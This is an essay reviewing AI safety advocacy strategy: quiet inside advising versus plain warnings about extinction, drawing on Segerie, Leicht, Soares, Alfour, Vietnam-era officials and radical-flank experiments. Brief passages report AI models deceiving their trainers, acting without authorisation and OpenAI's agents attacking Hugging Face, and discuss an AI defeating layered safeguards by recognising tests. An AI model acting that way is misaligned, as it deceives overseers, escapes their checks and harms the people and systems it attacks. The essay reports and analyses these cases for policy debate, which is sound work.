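Bluntness is riskier with a small executive because the adviser has so few chances. Suppose a blunt first meeting wins over one official in five and puts the others off for good. An adviser who meets 200 legislators ends up with about 40 allies and can do without the rest. An adviser who meets the four people who run AI policy has a 41% chance of winning over none of them, even if each decides independently. They probably won't, because they all know each other and the first one she puts off will tell the others. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how often bluntness ends a relationship. Segerie says he has found "empirically" that usefulness builds up over time, but he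 gives no comparison with similar officials who were approached bluntly.

In early notes, the useful assistant tailors advice by choosing which topics to cover, which is honest as long as the official doesn't mistake the selection for a ranking of the dangers. Segerie also says that an adviser's memos should reflect her understanding of the risks, and that at some point she must say what she believes or risk becoming a sycophant, but he doesn't say when.

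Segerie's follow-up essay favours somewhat more candour. He still thinks holding back can make sense in a first meeting, for instance to win a measure whose merits do not depend on understanding catastrophic risk. But he now warns that a recommendation is brittle if officials adopt it without the reasons behind it. The minister might just take the adviser's word that his rule should cover intrusions that no human directed. When companies complain about the cost of that clause, nobody in his department will know why it is there.

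### Why the approach of 2023 stopped working

In 2023, advocates of AI safety brought respected experts to leaders who knew little about AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, credits this approach with winning over Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who founded what is now the AI Security Institute and hosted the first AI safety summit. But in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht argues that the approach is obsolete, at least in the major AI countries.

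In 2023, politicians knew that they did not understand AI. They wanted experts to explain it, and they heard the experts' warnings along with the explanation. By 2025 they knew more, but they overestimated how much they understood. The experts also no longer looked neutral, because any aide could look up which side they had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested AI safety bill in California.

Advisers whom politicians see as lobbyists need political leverage, and Leicht thought the AI safety movement had very little. People told pollsters that they supported safety rules but did not rank AI among the issues they cared about most. Democrats had not adopted the cause, but it was associated with them closely enough to provoke Republicans. Congress sometimes passes laws quietly with votes from both parties, but only when the economic costs and political risks are low, and for many safety proposals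 both were high.

Segerie's experience partly contradicts this. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. If so, advisers can still make a first impression on many of them. Segerie knows Europe and international bodies best, while Leicht wrote mostly about Washington, which may explain some of the difference. Both could also be right about the same officials, who may know nothing about loss of control and still see no need to learn about it. Such officials are more likely to listen to someone who has helped them with their own problems.

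Leicht cautions advisers against repackaging their old proposals to suit whoever is in power. Officials will notice if the head of "AI security" asks for everything that the head of "AI safety" wanted last year. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), he describes organisations that rushed to add lines about beating China to their proposals after Donald Trump's re-election. He thinks many of them gave up a reputation for neutral expertise and gained only suspicion. He wants organisations to stress common ground where their views really fit the government's. He argues that those whose priorities do not fit can instead keep a reputation for independent expertise or help to shape the Democrats' platform.

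### Preparing while governments are uninterested

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the Paris AI summit in early 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends continuing to argue that the risks matter, but also doing two kinds of work that do not depend on winning that argument.

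One approach is to find proposals that reduce AI risk and also serve something the government already wants. A government that wants economic growth might support AI-assisted vaccine development, which would also help against pathogens engineered with AI. A government worried about cyberattacks on power stations might pay for crisis planning that would also help it notice early signs of worse dangers. Whittlestone insists that the other benefit be genuine and rules out false pretences. An adviser can therefore choose her topic and framing but cannot misstate her reasons.

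The other is to draft laws that cannot pass yet, so that they are ready if an accident or a startling new capability changes the politics. A new capability did so in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model with powerful cyber-security abilities. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) quotes an acquaintance in national security as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report that companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and that Trump administration officials then showed interest in clamping down on AI risks. Figures aligned with Silicon Valley had pushed back by early June, so an adviser who began drafting in April had about two months.

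Segerie admits CeSIA made mistakes in those months and was too slow. He thinks officials in a crisis take up plans that already have champions, from people they already trust, and that worse ideas win if nobody has built that support and trust beforehand. The ministers' staff he met took cyber-security more seriously because of Mythos, but their concern went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. He could grant that Anthropic was good at marketing and still tell them the underlying trend was real. A stranger might have found this harder, although we have only his account of the meetings.

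*Seductive Salience* (Leicht, 2026) gives a further reason to prepare early and quietly. Leicht argues that once the public cares strongly about an AI issue, its politics will follow the economy and the general mood more than the merits of any policy. He thinks rules for the most advanced models must be precise, because clumsy ones could do more harm than good. His example is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing members of Congress whom safety advocates had helped to interest in AI. He considers the bill incoherent and says that even its would-be supporters defend it only as a way to send a message. He would rather have given the two legislators workable ideas before they took up the issue. He concedes that people who think catastrophe is very likely may accept any progress, however unreliable.

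### Modest measures and layered safeguards

Segerie complains that people who campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI sometimes neglect easy measures that could pass now, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reporting. When the G7 countries drew up a questionnaire for AI companies to answer publicly, CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and about when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Officials could accept these questions without first agreeing that AI might escape human control.

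A modest measure can still be a poor use of an adviser's time if it does little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates Segerie cites, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort. He first estimated the risk under a strong international agreement with a slowdown at 7%, then revised it to 19%. If an adviser can raise the chance of an incident-reporting law by 20 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk by one point, she reduces the expected risk by 0.2 points. On Greenblatt's later figures, she could achieve the same reduction by raising the chance of the agreement by less than one percentage point.

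The argument for modest measures is therefore strongest if she can do almost nothing to bring about an agreement, or if the measures themselves make one more likely, as Segerie believes they can. Incident reports and outside testing produce evidence about whether current methods are working, and companies are reluctant to volunteer data that would justify restricting them. A government with that evidence would have a better reason to go further.

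Governments can also expand a law after it passes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over harm to children. Ministers have since added offences, and the regulator can extend its codes without new legislation. But the essay attributes the law's survival to strong public support for child safety, which advisers cannot build through private memos to officials.

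Leicht and Segerie disagree about whether a modest law makes the next one easier or harder to pass. Leicht thinks some small victories do damage. If safety advocates support a broad state AI bill and one of its clumsier provisions drives start-ups out of business, he expects opponents to blame the advocates in the next fight. In 2025 he advised advocates to save their political capital and even consider distancing themselves from such bills. Segerie, who says he has no experience of American politics, is more favourable to state legislation, and singles out the Californian legislator Scott Wiener as particularly effective in passing SB 53, a later AI safety law.

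Modest measures also have a technical justification. Safety engineers compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous event in five. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one event in 125. No single safeguard has to be very good, so an adviser can reasonably spend her time adding one more.

The calculation fails if one cause can defeat every safeguard. Suppose the AI system can get past all three in one case out of ten. In the other nine, they fail independently, just often enough that each still misses one event in five overall. All three now fail together about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as before, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. Segerie raises this objection himself. An AI system that can plan far ahead and knows when people are testing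 it might use the same abilities against every safeguard.

Segerie replies that audits, limits on deployment and liability rules should fail for different political, technical and legal reasons. He is less confident about technical safeguards, because people he respects think that monitoring a model's written reasoning and examining its internal activity may fail together too often to justify multiplying their chances of failure. His reply about laws has a similar weakness, because all three measures need a government willing to enforce them. He warns in his follow-up that without political will, the AI Act might lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly break it.

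His other reply is that some safeguards could catch an AI system misbehaving, which could persuade governments to do more. He has since become less hopeful about this too. Many people in AI safety had expected that evidence of a model deceiving its trainers would halt development. When Anthropic published such evidence, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted. Segerie still thinks layers of protection are unavoidable, since even a company that knew how to align its models would need to guard them against theft. That is a good reason to want layers, but it does not show that they will be enough.

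### What private access can cost

Other experts can point out a mistake that an adviser publishes, but nobody outside the ministry sees one in a private memo. If the mistake annoys one of the few officials who matter, he may stop listening to other AI safety groups too, and they would never learn why. Segerie can reply that some of the results become public, as the G7 questionnaire did. One of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. But citation counts cannot reveal bad advice that officials followed, or good advice that CeSIA never gave. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI also objects that officials cite language that was already inside the Overton window, the range of ideas they can discuss without political damage, and Segerie takes this objection seriously. An adviser could reduce these problems by asking a critic to read her memos before she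 sends them.

Private advice also keeps voters out of the discussion. Leicht says this worries him, but he thinks elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a solution first and let the public judge their record afterwards. However, voters cannot judge what part the advisers played in that record unless someone eventually publishes the advice.

A trusted adviser may also start to avoid subjects the official dislikes, because the longer she has been useful, the more she has to lose by raising them. Leicht describes how this can spread from what an organisation says to what it thinks about, as staff drop ideas before developing them because the current Congress would reject them. He thinks they should drop only ideas that no Congress would pass.

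Segerie suggests bringing officials together with people who will speak bluntly. AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events alongside the international AI summits, put policymakers in a room with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers catastrophe almost certain, and some of them left shaken. The organiser keeps her good relations with officials, and they still hear the warning, though they may not learn that she shares any of it. Segerie also thinks that advisers have had much less to lose by being frank since Mythos. Yet he admits that he still censors himself somewhat, and CeSIA took two weeks to decide not to sign a joint submission that named no risks.

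Advisers can lose access to the executive at an election. Segerie calls this one of the strongest objections to his approach and agrees that influence through legislatures and the public is slower but lasts longer. If CeSIA had three times the staff, he would put a third of them to work on parliament. He also concedes that much of his strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to engage through the end of 2028. His main answer is that people who can get access to the White House should prioritize doing so.

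An adviser can partly protect herself by being useful to officials without adopting their politics. Advice on how quickly hospitals should report break-ins will still be good under the next government. But Leicht warns that if the adviser has spent four years presenting it as part of one party's programme, the other party may reject both her and the reporting rule.

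## The case for stating the largest risks plainly

Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, tried to explain why American officials who doubted the Vietnam War did so little to stop it. Thomson had been one of them, as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Part of his answer was that they kept quiet to stay influential. Some people in AI safety think advisers on AI are making the same mistake and should tell officials plainly and early that AI could kill everyone.

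### The effectiveness trap

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset is his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that makes colleagues listen to him. An official who opposes the prevailing policy too often starts to lose this effectiveness, so he has to choose when to object.

Suppose an official doubts a plan to bomb North Vietnam. If she objects today, she will probably lose, and her superiors will take her less seriously. If she says nothing, she keeps her standing for a later decision that may matter more. She says nothing, the bombing goes ahead, and the men who approved it now have a stake in having been right. Thomson thought this made each later decision much harder to change, because changing course would mean disowning all the earlier ones. When the next decision comes, she has less chance of persuading anybody and just as much standing to lose,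 so the same reasoning justifies staying quiet then and at each decision after it, and she never objects.

Officials stayed silent even after promotion. Thomson saw this in men with wealth, fame and a secure place in history, who feared losing their connection with power. An American official also gave up more by resigning in protest than a British minister would, because the minister can keep arguing from the back benches of Parliament.

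A few officials did speak, and their colleagues came to accept dissent as their role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and the others asked him to make his case from time to time. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had heard him out, but the war kept growing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove". The White House also used its doubters to soothe critics of the war. It had Thomson prepare a pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and he tried unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

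Ball's experience suggests that candour is not enough. An adviser who brings up human extinction at every meeting may become known for it, and officials can enjoy her company without changing anything.

Thomson thinks silence did the most damage in the second half of 1964. Johnson had asked his chief advisers for as wide a range of options on Vietnam as possible. They agreed on bombing the North and presented it with two alternatives that no president could choose. Thomson thinks Johnson could have used his large election victory to start getting out, though he can't prove it, and he grants that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. His example is also a war that went badly, and he did not look for cases in which officials stayed silent and later achieved something as a result, so his essay explains how the trap works without establishing how often people fall into it.

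### Three charges against silence

Critics of tactical silence about AI say that it deceives the listener, that it doesn't work, and that it keeps everyone else from knowing how worried the experts are. They often make all three charges together, but any of them could be true without the others.

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by the AI researcher Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, makes the charge of deceit most bluntly. Leahy and Alfour had met many people in AI safety who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. These people considered a halt politically impossible, so they argued for milder measures and hid their real view, taking care not to state a falsehood. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false, and lying for personal gain because its purpose is to win influence.

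One reader replied that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and campaign for $15 because it might pass, without deceiving anyone. This is right as long as she does not hide her preference for $20. On the Alignment Forum, another reader objected that the essay assumes a duty to disclose and then treats every breach of it as a lie. In *On lies and liars*, Alfour conceded that he had left out some nuance, but he kept a very broad definition of lying that covers anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, even by accident. That definition is too broad to support an accusation of bad faith. But whether or not the adviser should be called a liar, it fairly covers her if she does not mention loss of control until the last page of her memo.

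Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, focuses more on whether silence works. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that superintelligence could wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

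Soares thinks people notice when a proposal is too small for the danger it is meant to address. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had not been frank enough. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to big companies, as though AI were any other young industry. Soares admits that the evidence fits both readings.

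Soares puts more weight on the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified praise, and one had no time. This is encouraging, but endorsing a book commits a person to very little. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Soares's friend also pointed out that frankness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

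Two of Soares's other reasons do not depend on how an audience reacts. First, he argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism will not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so an official could adopt all of them without reducing the main danger. Second, there may be too little time to lead officials gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones, since the heads of AI companies were already saying that AI might outperform human AI researchers within one to four years.

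One objection to advisers staying silent is that it misleads people outside the room about what experts think. Suppose a hundred experts advise governments, and sixty of them privately think AI development should stop, but only five say so because they are all afraid of looking extreme. A minister who asks around will conclude that one expert in twenty wants a halt. The five will look like cranks, which gives the other fifty-five another reason to keep quiet.

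People kept telling Leahy and Alfour that their support for a moratorium was a minority view, because so many safety specialists had publicly endorsed "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then used such a policy to present a moratorium as the extreme position. Leahy and Alfour tell colleagues who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of views considered acceptable in public, that their own statements set that range.

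This seems the strongest charge, because it would stand even if every silent expert gained the influence she hoped for. Surveys can reveal some of what experts think, though. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. A minister can learn this without any expert risking her reputation, but he cannot learn from it what his own advisers think.

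The charges also need different remedies. One honest sentence in a private memo is enough to fix the deceit. If Soares is right that silence doesn't work, that sentence should come near the top. To correct what other people believe about expert opinion, she has to speak in public.

### Officials who have never heard the argument

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) argues that persuading politicians to care about extinction risk is the easiest part of an adviser's job, because politicians, like other people, do not want to die. The adviser also has to get their attention, inform them, and give them something to do. Alfour thinks most policy organisations wrongly treat persuasion as the obstacle, which is why they worry so much about looking respectable. Most of the politicians he deals with have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He thinks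 advisers should consider compromises only once politicians know what the compromise is about.

Alfour's "spectre" is the habit of finding sensible alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction risk. A technical researcher can work on evaluations, a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction, and a donor can fund either. Alfour concedes that each choice is defensible, but argues that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for ten years. This resembles Thomson's trap, except that a whole community can fall into it without any one person repeatedly postponing anything.

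Segerie and Alfour agree that few influential policymakers have had a serious conversation about the risk. Segerie concludes that an adviser must first earn a hearing, while Alfour concludes that the adviser should ask for a meeting and tell them about the risk. As evidence, Alfour can cite the 112 British lawmakers who had backed ControlAI's campaign by February 2026.

One of Alfour's readers distinguished easy political acts from hard ones. A lawmaker may sign a general statement as soon as he learns of the danger. To pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money, he has to hold the view behind it firmly enough to defend it against them. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public commitments, each harder and more important than the last. If persuasion is the easy part, few of the lawmakers who signed should drop out as the commitments become harder.

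### Leaving an AI company

Employees of AI companies have the same reasons as advisers to hold back, and they could also lose their salaries. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation note, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

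A month later, Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. This problem is deeper than the effectiveness trap, in which Thomson's officials knew what they thought but did not say it. Someone who has talked herself out of a worry no longer has it to report. Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety work is failing to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He has a stake in people leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, which his letter says is short of people.

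The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think their organisation is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). An AI researcher who leaves can speak more freely, and people are more likely to believe her because she has given up a good job. But she can no longer see unreleased models or take part in the arguments about what to do with them. Exit can also weaken voice if the people who care most leave first, because those who remain are less likely to object. Yet managers have little reason to listen to objectors who will never leave.

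How much safety research loses when someone leaves an AI company depends on that person's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities, so his departure did not directly reduce safety research. Joe Benton did leave a safety team, but he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was going to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, where he could keep working on the same problem without working for a company that causes it.

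Two of Coxon's colleagues spoke out without leaving the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan treats these endorsements as the new part of the story, since researchers had resigned with similar warnings before.

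It is harder to tell how safe it is to speak up at OpenAI. David Robinson resigned from the company in 2026, and it dismissed three safety researchers, who disputed their dismissals in an open letter. According to Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said the firings might have a "chilling" effect on employees. That could happen whatever the actual reasons, because employees act on what they think the reasons were. Employees are somewhat safer when they speak up together. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta jointly asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

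Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when such models fail, the failures can be more serious. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorisation. They also argue that a less responsible rival, or China, would otherwise build more powerful AI first. Bengio rejects this because he thinks no company is ready to build such AI safely, and neither is the US or China. The companies' replies address the charge of recklessness, but not Coxon's complaint that people say one thing to the press and another in private.

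The companies' leaders had already begun to change on that point. In his September speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio said that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He says Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave speeches very similar to his own.

In 2023 Leahy and Alfour imagined that safety organisations, then company researchers, then company leaders would state the danger publicly, and that everyone could then coordinate against the race. Much of the talking has now happened. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that chief executives called for a slowdown, although the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had already alarmed people. Yet in September both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models. A few weeks is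 too short to judge the prediction, but companies that fear one another may keep racing even when everyone knows what everyone else believes.

### How plainly, and how soon

An adviser who speaks plainly can lose her access, and officials who punish her for it may also silence her successors. In an example from Thomson's essay, American diplomats who reported frankly from China during the Second World War later faced public attacks from Senate committees. Officers in Saigon remembered this twenty years later, and it made them less candid about the weakness of the government they were supporting.

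Soares answers that an adviser can be courageous in what she says without being rude. He would have her tell a senator what she believes, add that he need not agree, offer to explain whenever he likes, and meanwhile work with him where their interests overlap. The adviser with the memo on reporting could write, "I think loss of control is a greater danger than anything discussed here, and I can explain why whenever that is useful. My advice on the reporting rule follows." She could spend the rest of the memo, and the whole meeting, on hospitals and power companies. This approach is close to that of Segerie's useful assistant, except that the minister learns at the start what she thinks.

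An adviser can also mislead by overstating. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty but tells the minister that AI will kill us all, she is lying by Alfour's definition. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused Alfour's own organisation, ControlAI, of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes in an earlier campaign, and guessed that its real motive was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and referred Habryka to the longer report behind it.

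Soares does not want anyone to feign certainty. A reader commenting on his essay suggested that people find the position they can defend without embarrassment, which may be only that the threat is real and society is doing too little about it. Soares also objects to understatement, as when someone who thinks the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. Another reader warned that people have learned to ignore appeals like this. The adviser can avoid both false certainty and understatement if she gives the minister her own estimate of the risk and its range.

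Experts disagree about these figures. When Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small, a reader replied that he had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that AI safety has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. They work at Mechanize, an AI company that critics say will help to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute, as Bengio does on the other side. Only one endorsement of Soares's book expressed reservations. It came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration.

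Advisers should still speak up when experts disagree, but the disagreement limits what they can say on behalf of others. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what he knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not. A minister who has never met an informed sceptic might conclude that there are none. It would be more useful to tell him that his adviser puts the risk at one in twenty, that some informed people put it below one in a hundred, and that a senior researcher at a leading AI company puts it above one in ten. He could then ask what it would take to find out who is right.

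## The case for dividing the work between inside and outside advisers

One adviser can help a minister with the reporting rule and keep his trust, while another, who doesn't need to be invited back, tells him that AI could kill everyone. Each adviser would still face the tradeoff between decision relevance and independence, but the minister would get both the help with the rule and the warning.

Segerie, who argues for inside work, thinks both inside and outside work should exist and does not ask for less campaigning. In his follow-up essay, he concedes that international institutions have a "glass ceiling" for groups they see purely as advocates, and replies that mature policy fields have separate inside and outside voices.

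People also specialise in what they are good at. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that he works on cheap safety measures for AI companies partly because it suits him, and is excited about many of the radical projects his friends pursue. He also thinks the work is good for his judgment, because staff at AI companies know the subject and catch his weak arguments, whereas campaigners have to win the attention of people who know little about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates drift towards whatever sounds reasonable, and cited a 2021 forecast that put human-level AI at around 2050.

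Shlegeris's advantage may be smaller for someone who advises ministers. He says officials can at least make well-informed objections about how government works. They would catch an adviser's mistake about the civil service, but probably not one about loss of control.

### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke sorts experts by how they see the role of science and how they see democracy, a well-known scheme he summarises in *SERIES: Making sense of science in policy and politics*. On democracy, a review in *American Scientist* explains that some experts put their knowledge behind one interest among many, while others use it to clarify the choices for decision-makers.

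A pure scientist does research without engaging with policy. Pielke doubts that many exist, because funders expect results to be useful. A science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision maker. The AI Security Institute does this when it tests what a model can do, and the *International AI Safety Report* comes close when it reviews evidence without recommending policies.

An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option, as ControlAI does when it campaigns for a statutory regulator. An honest broker clarifies the options or adds new ones, and leaves the choice to the official. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website. On AI, an honest broker might explain to the minister what would follow from a reporting rule, a licensing system, a halt to the largest training runs, or no new law.

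Advocates can work inside or outside. CeSIA's private memos in favour of red lines are issue advocacy, just as ControlAI's public campaign is. Pielke accepts advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while posing as scientists or arbiters. He calls this "the fastest route to pathologically politicizing science". An insider would be a stealth advocate if she told the minister that the evidence required his rule to cover intrusions no human directed, when she mainly wanted that clause as a first step towards a halt.

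Pielke wants all four roles filled. This matters for AI because an arbiter answers only the questions she is asked, so someone else may have to raise the risk of losing control of AI. If only advocates raise it, the decision-maker may discount it. Pielke thinks committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals, who all have biases and rarely know everything relevant.

Others doubt that anybody can be a neutral broker. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan", who admits that her analysis serves some values over others but still tries to help people solve the problem together. This may be a more realistic aim for AI safety organisations. An adviser who fears catastrophe can tell a minister so and still fairly describe the options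 she dislikes.

### Organised disagreement

Even when all the roles are filled, a leader may not hear every adviser properly. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argued that leaders should organise disagreement among their advisers instead of suppressing it. Under his system of multiple advocacy, the leader makes sure every serious option has an advocate, compensates for differences in the advocates' resources, and tries to catch breakdowns in the process before they affect the decision.

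George wanted the president's national security assistant to manage this as a neutral "custodian". He thought the assistant should not also advise the president, defend existing policies in public, protect the president's political interests or carry out decisions, because these jobs would conflict with the custodian's role and undermine it.

Unequal resources would be a particular problem for AI. Segerie cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society, and one with academics. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) explains that George thought differing views were not enough unless their advocates had similar intellectual and bureaucratic resources. A minister who gives a campaigner the same half hour as a company with fifty lobbyists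 has not balanced the debate. He could do more by asking his own analysts to help her estimate what her proposal would cost.

Pfiffner compares two decisions on Vietnam. In 1954 President Eisenhower had his advisers debate in front of him and decided not to send ground troops. In 1965 President Johnson discouraged debate and escalated the war. John McCone, then the CIA's director, wrote that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion". Vice-President Hubert Humphrey tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965, and according to an account that George cites, the White House shut him out of its inner councils for months.

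The comparison favours multiple advocacy, but the two presidents faced different situations. George also noted that the 1954 debate was unusually vigorous even though no participant had an adequate analysis behind his position. Advocates who disagree about loss of control could also lack adequate analysis, and a well-run argument would not supply the missing evidence. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed three decades of research and found that practices like George's had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that leaders had applied them unevenly, which made them hard to evaluate.

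Multiple advocacy also works only if the leader wants to hear competing views. An adviser on AI risk can suggest whom a minister should meet, but she cannot make him listen to her critics or her more outspoken colleagues.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Outsiders may also make insiders more effective. A colleague told Segerie that outside pressure might have created the conditions for successes he credited to insiders. Segerie partly agreed. He said English-language press coverage of AI risk had often made access easier to get, but someone still had to use it.

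Outspoken groups might also make moderate requests look reasonable. Suppose the adviser asks the minister to extend his reporting rule to intrusions that no human directed. The request may strike him as odd on its own, but it may seem modest if a campaigner asked him the day before to stop all development of more powerful AI. Sociologists call the outspoken group a radical flank. Such a group could also do harm if the minister decides that everyone who worries about AI is an extremist.

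Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with American participants. Each participant read one of four descriptions of a group, which had either moderate or radical demands and either moderate or radical tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group in the same movement and said how much they supported that second group.

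The first experiment, with 1,116 people, concerned animal rights. The radical demand was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. The second, with 1,656 people, concerned the climate. The radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and activists with radical tactics damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. In both experiments the moderate tactics were peaceful marches or demonstrations and teach-ins. The table gives average support for the second group:

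| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate one. Both effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants who had read about radical tactics saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

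This is a problem for anyone who cites the research in favour of outspoken AI campaigns. ControlAI and most similar groups make radical demands by moderate means, such as briefings, open letters and peaceful protests, which puts them in the third row of the table. Support was slightly higher in that row than in the first in both experiments, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The tactics that did help moderates included vandalism and threats, which AI safety groups rightly reject.

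Other research is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two further experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the first, but in the second its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. Willer and Feinberg had themselves found, in six earlier experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause.

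None of these experiments tested experts who advise officials. The participants were members of the public who read about activists, often invented ones, and had no decision to make. A minister, by contrast, can question an adviser over several months and has to answer to companies and colleagues for what he does. Simpson and colleagues also note that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have exaggerated the contrast, and that opponents of a movement can try to convince people that its radicals and moderates are the same.

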